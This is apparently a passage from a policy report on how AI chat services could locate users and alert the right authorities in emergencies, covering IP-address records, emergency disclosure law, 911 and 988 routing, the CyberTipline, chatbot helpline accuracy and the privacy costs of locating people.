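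Germany's governing coalition has agreed to make providers store IP address assignments for several months, along with port numbers where these are needed to identify someone, according to heise online's *Data Retention*. The UK government can order a provider to retain data, which can include source and destination IP addresses and port numbers (UK government, *Notices regime code of practice*). The United States has no general retention law for internet providers, but *Unreliable Informants* (Mackey, Schoen and Cohn, 2016), a paper for the American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), found that most had chosen to keep records of who held an address.

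Retention periods matter less in an emergency than in an ordinary investigation, because police who hear of a threat the same night need a record that is only hours old. They can matter if a company takes weeks to report someone. If the chat service failed to log the port, the operator cannot tell which of its records is the right one, whatever duties it is under.

### From a subscriber to a front door

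According to Mackey and colleagues, the provider's record can be very reliable evidence of where a fixed broadband connection is. The record doesn't show who was using the connection, because the subscriber might be the landlord of a shared house or a café with fifty customers on its Wi-Fi.

With a mobile connection, the subscriber's address is only a billing address. The man in Leeds might have a contract that his employer pays for, or a prepaid SIM, which people in the United Kingdom can buy without giving a name. But the operator knows which mast his phone is using. If he sets off for Glasgow, a current mast location would help police far more than his home address.

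### Disclosure in an emergency

Getting a court order can take too long when someone's life is in immediate danger, so many countries let companies disclose data without one. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 2702 generally prohibits companies that carry or store communications for the public from giving their customers' messages to anyone else, or their customers' records to the government. It makes an exception if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay.

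"Any person" includes someone who has never used the service, such as the woman in Glasgow. The exception can apply twice, once when a chat company gives police its log and again when an internet provider gives them the subscriber record. But it only permits disclosure, so a provider that doubts the emergency can refuse and wait for a court order. Some states do require mobile operators to give police a phone's location in an emergency.

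Other countries have comparable rules:

- **Canada:** The federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, allows disclosure to a person who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then tell the individual in writing without delay, which could be awkward if that individual is the one making the threat.
- **European Union:** Data protection law allows companies to use and share personal data when this is necessary to protect somebody's life. A separate regulation on electronic evidence, with a start date of August 18, 2026, lets authorities in one member state send a binding order directly to a provider in another. The normal deadline is ten days, and in an emergency it is eight hours.
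- **United Kingdom:** Police can compel a provider to disclose communications data once they have an authorisation, which can be verbal in urgent cases.

British police can move quickly under these rules. In one case in IPCO's report for 2024, officers responding to a crime in progress got verbal approval and obtained data on what they thought was the victim's mobile number. Within an hour they had received a second number and obtained data on that too. A witness had given incorrect digits for the first number. IPCO also notes that authorities were marking more and more requests as urgent, which put pressure on the staff who approve them.

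Companies' transparency reports typically give the number of emergency requests they receive from authorities and how often they disclosed data, but response times are hard to find. Anthropic reported no emergency requests for late 2025. Some delay is unavoidable because a careful company has to check who is asking. Criminals have posed as police officers and sent false emergency requests to obtain people's data.

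### When the companies are in different countries

The chat company in the Leeds case is probably American, while the mobile operator and the police are British. The American statute's emergency exception covers disclosure to a "governmental entity", which means a federal, state or local body in the United States. The company can therefore give the man's messages to the FBI but not directly to West Yorkshire Police. The statute doesn't stop a company from giving foreign police records such as an IP address and a port, so an American company could send West Yorkshire Police the log entry at once and let the FBI pass on the messages.

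The United Kingdom and the United States also have an agreement that lets British agencies obtain data directly from American companies. One way they can do this is with a production order, which a judge must approve. According to IPCO, only the National Crime Agency, the Metropolitan Police and its counter-terrorism command obtained data with these orders in 2024, and the number of cases IPCO reviewed was relatively low. A force in Yorkshire is unlikely to rely on this route for an urgent case at night.

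Once British police have the log entry, they can go to the British operator under their own law. This is harder if the address belongs to a company abroad. With a travel eSIM, the address might belong to a gateway company in the Netherlands, a Polish operator might have issued the eSIM, and only the shop that sold it might have the customer's name. If the address belongs to a VPN company, police have to ask that company who was connected, and it may have kept no record.

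### Searches of the wrong home

Mackey and colleagues describe two cases in which police traced a connection to the right building but suspected the wrong people. In Seattle in 2016, six officers arrived at 6 a.m. to search the home of two privacy activists for child abuse images. The couple ran an exit relay for Tor, a network that hides users' IP addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers, so strangers' traffic appeared to come from their flat. Tor publishes a searchable list of these relays, which police could have checked in minutes. In Buffalo, New York, police arrested a man whose neighbour had been using his open Wi-Fi.

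The EFF paper recommends treating an IP address like a tip from an anonymous informant. An officer seeking a search warrant would have to explain where the IP address came from, how it was linked to a home, and what else supports the link. The paper also suggests that officers check for Tor, VPNs and shared connections, ask the internet provider for its records, and watch the property before searching it where practical. EFF campaigns against excessive surveillance, and the striking examples it chose can't show how often such searches happen.

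British records come closer to that, because public authorities have to report their errors to IPCO. In 2017, mistakes with communications data led police to interview or arrest 19 innocent people in 11 cases, according to The Independent. The causes varied:

- A provider gave police two customers for one correctly made request. Nothing linked the two except that they lived in the same area, but police went to both homes at the same time. One man later confessed, and the other home belonged to an innocent family whose devices the police took away (IPCO's 2017 report).
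- A provider's own records paired customers with the wrong addresses. Police carried out searches in two separate investigations and arrested one of the occupants (IPCO, also 2017).
- Police misread the data that came back about some defamatory posts, then searched the home of an innocent family and seized all their internet devices (IPCO's 2018 report).

A chat company would have struggled to prevent the second of these, because even an accurate log entry can lead to the wrong address if the internet provider's customer records are wrong.

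Going by more recent figures, such errors seem rare as a share of all requests. In 2024, British authorities made 345,567 authorisations for communications data of all kinds and reported 1,730 errors in which someone obtained data by mistake, equal to 0.5% of authorisations. About 27% of the errors that IPCO broke down by type involved a wrong time or date. IPCO still calls linking an IP address to a property or a person the biggest risk of a serious error, so the rate for IP addresses may well be higher than 0.5%. The count excludes errors that nobody noticed.

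IPCO classed none of the 2024 errors as serious, compared with 24 in 2017. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable. The IPCO report for 2017 gave a visit to the wrong person as an example of an error that could be serious, whereas the commissioner decided in 2024 that people whom police had visited by mistake had not suffered significant harm. Some of the improvement may still be real, because British authorities introduced checks by colleagues in 2017.

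Police went to the wrong address in four of the nine errors that IPCO investigated in 2024. In three of the four, they were trying to help someone: the helpline's caller, a suicidal person who had rung 999, and a missing person. In the 999 case, somebody had written down one digit of the phone number incorrectly. The fourth was a child grooming case that began with an IP address missing some digits. The operator had warned of this in a note attached to the data, but officers still questioned the occupants of an unconnected home.

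A chat company can easily prevent some of these mistakes by sending the IP address, port and time in writing, copied from its log, with "UTC" next to the time. Reading them out over the phone makes errors more likely. According to IPCO, an urgent verbal request about a vulnerable missing person in 2017 led to an extra letter being added to the person's online username.

How police use the result also matters. Officers who knock and ask whether everyone is all right can discover a mistake in a few minutes, as they did with the helpline's caller. In the Seattle case, officers spent over an hour searching the couple's computers.

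### Buying the link instead

Data companies sell lists that link IP addresses to households, mainly so that advertisers can choose which homes see their streaming ads. A chat company could buy such a list and get a street address without involving the police or an internet provider, but the address would usually be wrong.

Two American industry groups, the Coalition for Innovative Media Measurement (CIMM) and Go Addressable, commissioned the data-checking firm Truthset to test these lists. Six data companies supplied all the pairs of IP and postal addresses they had for December 2024 to February 2025, which came to 938 million distinct pairs. Two internet providers and a company that sells television channels over the internet supplied random samples of their subscriber data. Truthset used these samples to train and test a model that gives each pair an accuracy score between 0 and 1.

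Truthset's *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) found that data companies' links from IP addresses to postal addresses were accurate 13% of the time on average. The worst company scored 4% and the best 18%.

The data companies linked each IP address to an average of 1.8 postal addresses, whereas the internet providers' records had one. Even if the right home were always included, about 44% of the links would be wrong. Out-of-date links probably explain some of the other errors. A buyer also couldn't rely on agreement between sellers, because 93% of the links appeared in only one company's data.

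The exact figures call for caution because Truthset labels all its results preliminary, and most of the 938 million scores are a model's estimates, not checks against a subscriber record. The sponsors also have an interest in the outcome. PPC Land reports that Go Addressable's founders include Comcast's and DirecTV's advertising businesses, and the study recommends buying data from companies that know their own subscribers, as television distributors do. But the figures would have to be very wrong for it to be safe to send police to a home on this evidence. For one real household in the study, nine of the 11 IP addresses in the lists were wrong.

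## How much location is enough to choose a national or local authority

A chat service can usually let the police find the street address, but it has to know which authority covers the person's location. Whether a location estimate is good enough to choose an authority depends on how large its error is compared with the area that authority covers.

### How often an error crosses a boundary

Suppose a police force covers a square with sides of *s* kilometres, and a user is equally likely to be anywhere in it. A lookup places the user *d* kilometres from their real position, in a random direction. The service contacts the wrong force whenever the lookup places the user outside the square.

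An error at an angle θ from due east moves the position *d*|cos θ| kilometres east or west and *d*|sin θ| kilometres north or south. The east–west movement pushes out only the users who were already close to that edge, which leaves a share 1 − *d*|cos θ|/*s* inside. The north–south movement works the same way, so the share who stay inside the square is

(1 − *d*|cos θ|/*s*) × (1 − *d*|sin θ|/*s*)

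Over all directions, |cos θ| and |sin θ| each average 2/π, and their product averages 1/π. Multiplying out the brackets, averaging and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability of contacting the wrong force:

*P* = 4*d*/(π*s*) − *d*²/(π*s*²)

The formula holds when *d* is at most *s*. If *d* is larger than the square's diagonal, about 1.4*s*, the position always lands outside the square.

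The table shows the effect that location errors of 8 km and 180 km would have in areas of different sizes. These distances are roughly IPinfo's median errors for fixed and mobile networks, respectively, in the test by Nabi and colleagues.

| Area | Side of the square | Wrong area with an 8 km error | Wrong area with a 180 km error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city | 10 km | 81% | 100% |
| An English county | 50 km | 20% | 100% |
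| A region | 200 km | 5% | 89% |
| A country the size of the UK | 500 km | 2% | 42% |

West Yorkshire Police covers an area slightly smaller than a square 50 km on each side. A location estimate that is off by 8 km would lead to the right force there four times out of five, but one that is off by 180 km never could.

Errors vary, and the median doesn't show how large the worst ones are. About one fixed-network lookup in ten is off by hundreds of kilometres. If the other nine were all off by 8 km, each would have a 20% chance of leading to the wrong force. Assuming the one large error always does, the overall chance would be 0.9 × 20% + 10%, or 28%. Databases also tend to place users in large cities, so people in a small force's area next to a big city are probably matched to the wrong force more often than the formula predicts.

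### Why the formula fails for countries

The last figure in the table is far too high. If errors of 180 km went in random directions, about four in ten mobile users in a country the size of the United Kingdom would appear to be abroad, yet each database in the test gave the wrong country for fewer than 1% of all observations. Only 5,358 of the 37,302 observations were clearly mobile, so the error rate for mobile users could be higher than the overall rate. But even if all the wrong-country results had come from those 5,358 observations, their error rate would have been below 7%.

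The formula fails because most location errors stay within the correct country. A mobile operator usually has a licence for one country and puts its internet gateways there, and the registries record which country each block of addresses belongs to. A lookup for the man in Leeds is unlikely to return Amsterdam, because his operator has no reason to send his traffic through that city.

More than half of the Asian observations were off by over 100 km, but Asia had the fewest observations placed in the wrong country of any continent. Nabi and colleagues conclude that most of the Asian errors were large but within the same country.

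IP location is much less reliable for identifying a state or province than a country, because one gateway often serves several states or provinces. The country can also be wrong when the network crosses a national border, as with roaming SIMs, satellite links and VPNs. Small territories may also depend on a neighbour's networks. Two of the databases placed 15 observations from the Turks and Caicos Islands in Jamaica. A service deciding whether to trust the country should therefore consider the type of connection more than the database's typical error in kilometres.

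### How American emergency calls reach the right centre

The American emergency number, 911, has had a similar problem for decades, even with much better location data. When it began in 1968, telephones stayed in one place, and the phone company knew which emergency call centre covered each one. Mobile operators instead sent each call to the centre for the first mast that picked it up. That mast can be across a county line or a river from the caller.

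*Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* (2024), a rule from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, cites an industry estimate that this system sent about 12% of calls to the wrong centre. That would be nearly 19 million of the roughly 158 million mobile 911 calls Americans made in 2022. Intrado, a company that handles emergency calls, put the rate at 11% or more in Palm Beach County, Florida, and at 20–50% along the edges of the centres' areas. *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2024) describes her visit to the 911 centre in Little Rock, Arkansas, where staff showed her that a mobile 911 call from inside the building would go to a different centre.

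The square formula gives a 12% chance of choosing the wrong area when the error is about a tenth of the square's side. The United States has 5,748 emergency call centres. If they shared its land equally, each would cover a square with sides of about 40 km, and an error of 4 km would send 12% of calls to the wrong centre. Call centres in cities cover much smaller areas, so they need more accurate location estimates.

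The 2024 rule requires operators to route calls by the phone's own position where they can. The phone combines satellite signals, nearby Wi-Fi networks and other sensors, and reports how uncertain the result is. An operator must use the position if it arrives in time and is accurate to within 165 metres at 90% confidence. Otherwise the operator uses the best location information it has, which may still be the mast's location.

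The big operators had already started doing this voluntarily, but disagreed about the threshold:

- AT&T required 165 metres and could route more than 80% of mobile 911 calls this way.
- Verizon required 200 metres.
- T-Mobile required 300 metres, and more than 95% of the estimates available at the time of routing qualified.

All three used 90% confidence. Making the threshold stricter would return more calls to the old method, but reduce the number routed using positions that might be across a boundary. Even an error of 300 metres is small compared with the width of most centres' areas. In a square area 50 km on each side, it would lead to the wrong centre less than 1% of the time.

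National operators had until November 13, 2024 to adopt location-based routing for 911 voice calls, and smaller ones until May 13, 2026, according to the International Association of Fire Chiefs' summary, *Federal Communications Commission Adopts Rule Requiring Location-Based Routing for 9-1-1 Calls* (2024). The rule also covers real-time text, in which each character appears as the sender types it. The FCC put off a decision on ordinary text messages, partly because the industry had no agreed standard for them.

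When a chat company raises an alert itself, the phone network locates the employee who calls rather than the user. If an employee in San Francisco dials 911 about a user in Houston, the call goes to San Francisco, so the employee has to find out which centre in Texas is responsible and ring its ordinary number.

### A directory of service areas

The internet standard RFC 5222, published in 2008, defines a protocol called LoST (Location-to-Service Translation) for looking up the responsible centre automatically. A device sends a LoST server its location, as coordinates or a street address, and the service it wants, such as police or ambulance. The server replies with the contact address of the centre responsible for that place. It can also include the local emergency number, the boundary of the centre's area and the time when the answer expires.

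A moving phone that has the boundary can keep using the same answer until it leaves the area. No organisation has to maintain a map of the whole world, because a server that doesn't cover a place can refer the query to one that does.

The United States is moving to next-generation 911, which carries emergency calls over internet technology. The industry's standard for it uses LoST. The phone company uses the phone's location to send the call to a regional emergency network, which then looks up the right call centre. The FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2024) sets deadlines for phone companies to take part.

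LoST would match a location to an authority, but a chat company would still need the right location. If the company entered the exit point of the man in Leeds, even a perfect directory would return the Metropolitan Police. No public LoST directory seems to cover every country either, so a company with users worldwide would still have to compile much of its own list of authorities.

But a directory could also help a company check whether its estimate is precise enough. The company could look up 100 points spread across the area where the user might be, instead of just one. If the directory returns the same police force for 95 of them, the estimate is probably precise enough for a local alert. If it returns six different forces in the same country, the company should choose a national body. Unlike the square formula, this method works for areas of any shape. The company could also give more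 weight to points in towns, where more people live.

### A crisis line that uses only a broad area

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, an American network of more than 200 crisis centres, makes do with much less location than 911. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes how it routed each kind of contact as of March 2026:

| Contact | What decides the local centre | Planned change |
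|---|---|---|
| Call | The caller's approximate location | Smaller operators must supply this by December 14, 2026 |
| Text | The area code of the phone number | Approximate location from April 2027, and from October 2028 for smaller operators |
| Web chat | The ZIP code the user types in before the chat | None |

For calls to 988, the mobile operator uses the mast to estimate the caller's broad area, which is called georouting. It must keep the location imprecise enough that 988 can't tell which mast the phone used. Knowing the right part of the state is enough to find a counsellor who knows the local clinics and mobile crisis teams, which is the aim of georouting.

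Until September 2024, 988 routed calls by the caller's phone number. The FCC's *Implementation of the National Suicide Hotline Act of 2018* (2025), the order that extends georouting to texts, cites a 2016 Pew Research Center estimate that about 10% of American adults had a mobile number from a state they didn't live in. The figure is old, but it compares well with MaxMind's estimate that its own IP lookups give the wrong American state about 20% of the time. If a chat company has a user's phone number, the area code could be better evidence of the user's home state than the IP address, although the user may be travelling.

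Mental health groups strongly support local routing. Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the network, told the FCC that many people who contact 988 need a referral to services in their own community. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention pointed out that students often keep a phone number from home while living elsewhere. Vibrant also cited a poll in which 52% of people said they'd be more likely to use 988 if it connected them with a local or in-state centre.

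If nobody at a local centre answers a call within about two minutes, or a text or chat within five, 988 passes it to a national backup centre. Officials told GAO that they chose these limits to balance the value of a local answer against how long a person in crisis has to wait. Local centres answered about 76% of calls between July 2022 and September 2025.

The new text rule doesn't cover messages from apps that run over the internet. An industry group, the Voice on the Net Coalition, argued that a company that doesn't operate the network can't get the location from it. An AI chat company is in the same position. 988 deals with this in its web chat by asking users for a ZIP code, which is probably the best model for a chatbot that offers a local service.

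A broad area is not enough to send an ambulance. Counsellors at 988 can't see a caller's exact location, according to CBS News. They try the least invasive response first, and in rare cases, when a life may depend on it, they ask a 911 dispatcher to find out where the call is coming from.

### Referring reports to countries

The CyberTipline is the closest existing system to what AI companies need. It sends reports of online child sexual exploitation to police around the world, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, has run it since 1998. US law requires American companies to report to it when they become aware of child sexual abuse material or certain related crimes. Most reports concern other countries because these companies have users worldwide.

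A company reports what it knows to NCMEC, ideally including the IP address, port and time of the user's file upload. NCMEC associates the report with a country, such as the one the IP address resolves to, and makes it available to the responsible police there. The police can then ask the internet provider for the subscriber record. If later analysis shows that the case also involves another country, NCMEC can refer it there too. Pfefferkorn writes in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that NCMEC may also try to locate the victim.

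NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year. About 77% concerned users outside the United States, 9% users inside it, and 14% had an unknown origin. NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories. Of the roughly 2 million American reports, NCMEC could not place 153,000 in a state. Those went to federal agencies, which don't need to know the state to start work.

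More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC names 12 companies that each sent at least 100 reports, more than half of which lacked this information. They include four AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million reports, about 5% of the industry's total, about material it had detected in AI training data, where there was no user to locate. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI in early 2026.

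NCMEC couldn't identify a relevant jurisdiction for about 4% of reports from 2021 to 2023 and more than 8% of the industry's reports in 2024, according to *Briefly*, its position paper on reporting by online platforms. These percentages overstate the increase, because NCMEC and Meta started combining many near-identical reports in 2024, which greatly reduced the total. NCMEC's figures imply about 36 million reports in 2023 and 21 million in 2024, so at those rates the number without an identified jurisdiction rose only from about 1.4 million to 1.7 million.

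None of these figures measures how often NCMEC sends a report to the wrong country. A report about a user outside Germany who connects through a German VPN server could go to German police and count as a success. NCMEC doesn't seem to publish how often police send a report back because the suspect was somewhere else.

Most CyberTipline reports are also less urgent than a threat alert. In 2025, NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in every 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. For the others, a few days' delay may be acceptable. Still, the system shows that an IP address is enough to sort millions of reports by country, and that a national body can accept a case before anyone knows the town.

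### Whether chatbots give the right country's helpline

Chatbots have often failed to show users an emergency number, although this requires knowing only the user's country and should be the easiest task. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots. Scienceline reports that 24 were meant for mental health care and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini.

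Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* found that most of the chatbots the researchers tested gave American phone numbers. Even after the researchers told them the location, only just over half gave the correct emergency number. The researchers rated more than half of the responses as marginal and nearly half as inadequate.

The first failure may come from software that defaults to the United States when it has no location for the user. The second has little to do with location. If a chatbot has correctly placed the user in Poland and still gives a wrong number, it needs a reliable list of numbers.

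Small mental-health apps made up most of the study's sample, so its results are better evidence about those apps than about the best-known chatbots. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the ChatGPT and Gemini models it tested. A new test would need to cover many countries and include users on VPNs.

Some models don't give a phone number at all. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* tested models from mid-2025 and found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT encouraged users to seek help in every response. They were much less likely to name a specific resource, such as a hotline, so a user might not know whom to call. DeepSeek did best at this, scoring 0.83, while Grok 3 never named a resource.

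A correct number isn't enough either. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports newer research finding that chatbots had improved, but that adding a hotline or an expression of concern to a response doesn't solve the problem on its own.

### Whom to tell

Apart from improving its own replies, a chat service has four main options. They need very different amounts of location.

**The chatbot could show the user local numbers.** The former dispatcher who wrote for Police1 suspects that this simple option might also be the most effective. The chatbot would offer one-tap buttons for the emergency number and a crisis line, ask the user to confirm their address, and explain what the dispatcher will want to know. The service only has to get the country right. Once an American user presses the button, the phone network can route the call to the right centre using a location that the chat company never had. But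 this depends on the user wanting help. The man in Leeds, for example, would have to choose to ring a British helpline for people worried about their own violence towards a partner.

**A service could notify a contact the user chose in advance.** The same article proposes a button that shares the screen with that person. The service could also message the contact directly if the user had agreed to that. It wouldn't need to estimate a location, because a contact such as a sister or flatmate probably knows where the user lives and may know where they are at the time. For a suicidal user, this could be faster than contacting any authority.

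Messaging the user's chosen contact is much riskier when the user has threatened someone else. The man in Leeds might have chosen his partner as his contact while they were still together and never changed it. A message asking her to check on him would send her to the person who wants to hurt her. A contact may also warn the user that the police are coming, or be the person the user is afraid of. So the service would have to read the conversation before messaging a contact, and it probably shouldn't message one at all for most threats against other people.

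One option is to **alert a local authority**, since local police can act soonest and may already know the people involved. Anthropic did this when it reported the threat against its chief executive to the San Francisco police. The former dispatcher is open to it under strict conditions, but doesn't want a chatbot "quietly dialing 911 behind someone's back". An alert would have to arrive as data on a screen, in a standard format that gives the source, time, location, confidence and a contact. Each centre would decide whether to accept alerts, and a supervisor would decide whether to send anyone.

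According to the article, it is more realistic for now to put a crisis counsellor between the chatbot and the 911 dispatcher. With the user's agreement, the chatbot would connect them to a counsellor and pass on a short summary. The counsellor could calm the situation, send a mobile crisis team or ring 911 in the right area. If the counsellor rang 911, the dispatcher would get an ordinary call from a person who could answer questions.

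**A service can refer the case to a national body.** The CyberTipline works this way, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported threats to the FBI. The service only has to identify the right country. The national body, or a force it contacts, can obtain the subscriber record and find out which local force to involve.

The drawback is that a national body may have thousands of other reports and still has to persuade a local force to act, which may explain part of the eight-day delay in the case near Seoul. NCMEC marks reports with too little detail as "informational", and some police agencies have chosen not to receive those. An alert that gives only a country and a worrying sentence could also be ignored, so the service should include the IP address, port and time.

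NCMEC wants laws that encourage companies to include such details in their reports. Some companies object to the cost, and some privacy advocates think companies should disclose the details only case by case, when police ask or a court orders it. The case-by-case approach is hard to apply in an emergency, because police can't ask about a threat they haven't heard of.

### When a wrong alert costs more than a delay

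The choice between a local and a national authority is mostly about delay. Alerting a local police force is faster if it is the right one but may cause a long delay if it is not, while a national referral always adds some delay.

Suppose a correct local alert is the starting point. A national referral takes *n* hours longer, and a local alert to the wrong force takes *w* hours longer, because somebody has to notice the mistake and start again. If the local choice is right with probability *p*, its average extra delay is (1 − *p*) × *w*. The local alert is faster on average if this is less than *n*, which means

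*p* > 1 − *n*/*w*

If we assume for illustration that a national referral adds one hour and a wrong local alert adds six, alerting the local authority is faster on average only if it is the right one more than 83% of the time. When the lookup has an 8 km error and each local authority covers a square 50 km on a side, the lookup picks the right one about 80% of the time, so the service should narrowly prefer the national body. If the user also mentions a tram line in the same city, the probability may well rise above 83%. With a 180 km error, the local choice is almost always wrong, and the service should go to the national body at once.

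Emergency calls can tolerate more routing errors because *w* is so small. A dispatcher who gets a call for another county can usually transfer it in about a minute, and the caller is still on the line to describe a street or building. An officer who receives a chat alert has no caller to ask and may not realise that the alert concerns another force's area.

Even a short delay in reaching the right emergency centre can be fatal. In December 2015, Shanell Anderson accidentally drove into a pond in Georgia, near a county line, and rang 911. A mast in Fulton County picked up her call, but she was in Cherokee County. Dispatchers lost minutes working out where she was, and she drowned. After a stray bullet hit Ma Kaing outside her home in Denver in 2022, four calls from her family and neighbours reportedly went to an adjacent centre, and three of the callers hung up after minutes on hold. The FCC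 estimates that its routing rule will save 13,837 lives a year, but that figure is much more exact than the evidence allows because it depends on the rule making help arrive a full minute sooner.

Average delay can also be the wrong thing to compare. The man in Leeds needs about four hours to drive to Glasgow, so the better choice is the one more likely to reach somebody within that time. If a national referral takes one hour and correcting a wrong local alert takes six, the referral probably arrives in time and the corrected alert doesn't. But a national body that handles such cases only on weekdays would be the worse choice on a Sunday morning, however good its legal powers are.

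Wrong alerts can do harm besides wasting time, and this harm grows with the precision of the alert. If a case goes to the police force for the wrong area, an officer loses an hour of work. If the alert includes a wrong street address, armed police may arrive at the home of someone who has done nothing. A service should therefore require much stronger evidence to pass on an address as the user's than to name a force, and it can name a country on weaker evidence still.

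A service can also combine the two options. It could alert the most likely local force and the national body at the same time, as long as it tells each about the other so that they don't both assume somebody else is dealing with the case. Or it could use a timer, as 988 does, calling the local force first and contacting the national body if the local force hasn't confirmed within, say, 15 minutes that the case is theirs.

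The man in Leeds wrote from a mobile network, so the company should contact a national body first. If he had written from home broadband that a lookup placed in Leeds, and had mentioned walking back from Leeds station that evening, the company would have good reason to ring West Yorkshire Police first.

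## What locating people costs in privacy

To alert the right police force about the man in Leeds, a chat service has to be able to locate any of its users, and almost none of them will ever threaten anyone. This has four separate costs in privacy, and a measure that reduces one can increase another:

- Collection: the service gathers or estimates the locations of many people in order to find a few.
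- Inference: it works out a location that someone chose not to give.
- Disclosure: it passes the location to an authority.
- Reuse: somebody later uses the stored location for another purpose.

### Locating many people to find a few

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has 10 million users in a month, and 100 of them write something that reveals a true emergency. Its software flags 90 of the 100, along with 0.1% of everybody else, or about 10,000 people. Reviewers read the flagged conversations and confirm 81 of the 90 true emergencies, but also mistakenly confirm 200 false alarms. The table shows how many people the service locates, depending on how long it waits before locating anyone.

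| When the service locates people | People located | In a true emergency | Located for nothing, per true emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they open the chat | 10,000,000 | 100 | about 100,000 |
| After software flags a message | 10,090 | 90 | 111 |
| After a reviewer confirms the threat | 281 | 81 | 2.5 |

If users are located only after their conversations are flagged, 99.9% of them are not located. Waiting for a reviewer to confirm the flag makes the number located 36 times smaller. But the reviewers miss nine emergencies, and they read about 10,000 private conversations in which nobody was in danger. Some of those users would probably have preferred a computer looking up their city to a person reading their conversation.

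Without reviewers, roughly *f*/(*s* × *b*) people are located unnecessarily for each emergency the software catches, where *f* is the share of ordinary users it flags, *s* is the share of emergencies it catches and *b* is the share of users in an emergency. Here that is 0.001/(0.9 × 0.00001), or about 111 people. If emergencies were ten times rarer, it would be about 1,110.

How rare emergencies are depends on what counts as one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 150 times the rate in the example, and if all of these users counted as emergencies, the service would locate fewer than one person unnecessarily for each true emergency. But most of them probably don't need a police visit, so a broad definition makes the ratio look better while the service locates far more people.

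The first row is close to current practice for countries, since Anthropic already infers a country or region for all users. A service can still postpone looking up the city or having a model search the conversation for clues.

A service that postponed the lookup and ran it on only 281 people would still depend on a database of phone positions that vendors had gathered from many others, including people who had never used the service.

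Police in Virginia had no suspect after a man robbed a credit union in May 2019. According to the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about every phone inside a circle on a map at a certain time. Google sent anonymised positions for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Officers then obtained two hours of movements for nine of those users, and finally asked for the names of three.

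One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who was sentenced to more than 11 years in prison. In finding him, police saw the locations of 18 other people and learned the names of two of them. *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026) reports that Chatrie's lawyers argued Google also had to search the location data of millions of people to find those 19.

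Before there is an alert about the man in Leeds, software reads everybody's messages, which resembles searching for every phone near a place. The alert itself starts with a known account, so nobody has to do a phone search to locate him.

### Inferring what someone left out

People can hardly object to an inference they don't expect. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 240 American adults could anticipate what a language model infers. Each participant read four short comments and rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes, such as age or location. A model could infer one attribute from each comment, and participants recognised it 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random guessing.

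Participants did best with location, at 67%, and worst with occupation, at 21%. People therefore seem to have some idea that a chatbot can work out where they are. But participants also tended to suspect location when a comment revealed only a birthplace, so part of the 67% may reflect general suspicion. They also knew the study was about privacy and would probably notice less in an ordinary chat.

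Participants then tried to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. They succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", which still revealed the city because few palaces have such a story. One participant hid the city better by writing about an executed man at a "local ghost story spot".

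Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective method. Leaving out the revealing detail or making it vaguer worked more often. A tool designed to remove names and other explicit identifiers succeeded at most 24% of the time, even among the comments where it found something to remove. All the comments were artificial, and people might take more care with their own private information.

Hiding where a photograph was taken raises a similar problem. Shi and colleagues found that broad features such as climate and vegetation mostly reveal the region, while small, distinctive details reveal the exact place. Their tool for making a photo seem to show another place could protect someone from a stalker, but in an emergency it could lead a service to alert authorities in the wrong country. A tool that only blurred the details might hide the street but leave the country recognisable.

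Better defences may take a while. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% were about models memorising their training data or about direct leaks of chats. The remaining 8% covered inference and two other topics.

### People whom a disclosed location can endanger

The woman in Glasgow may have moved there so that her former partner couldn't find her. Shi and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice estimate that 2.7 million Americans aged 16 or over were stalked with technology in 2019. They also mention a stalker who located a woman from the reflection in her pupils in a selfie.

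A service that wanted to warn the woman in Glasgow could have an AI agent search the web for her address. Such agents can find very obscure facts. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's research feature finding the name of somebody's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. But if the address ended up in the stalker's chat history, or in a document that his lawyer later received, the service would have found her for him. It is safer for the service to give police her first name and the man's words and let them look for her. Even that carries some risk, because some abusers are police officers.

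Dissidents have reason to fear the authorities who can obtain their location. Chatrie's lawyers warned that a government could draw a geofence around a church, a political rally or a gun shop and learn who was there. A government could also use a chat service's alert system to identify its critics, by insisting that criticism of its leaders counts as a threat. If the company stores a precise location for every user, it has more data to give that government.

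Some governments also punish people for things they might tell a chatbot in confidence. Around twenty countries still criminalize attempted suicide, and more than sixty criminalize sex between men or between women. Suppose a gay teenager in one of those countries writes that his father has read his messages and beaten him, and that he wants to die. If the service locates him correctly and contacts the right police force, officers might arrest him or take him back to his father. Referring him to a local charity's helpline would probably be safer.

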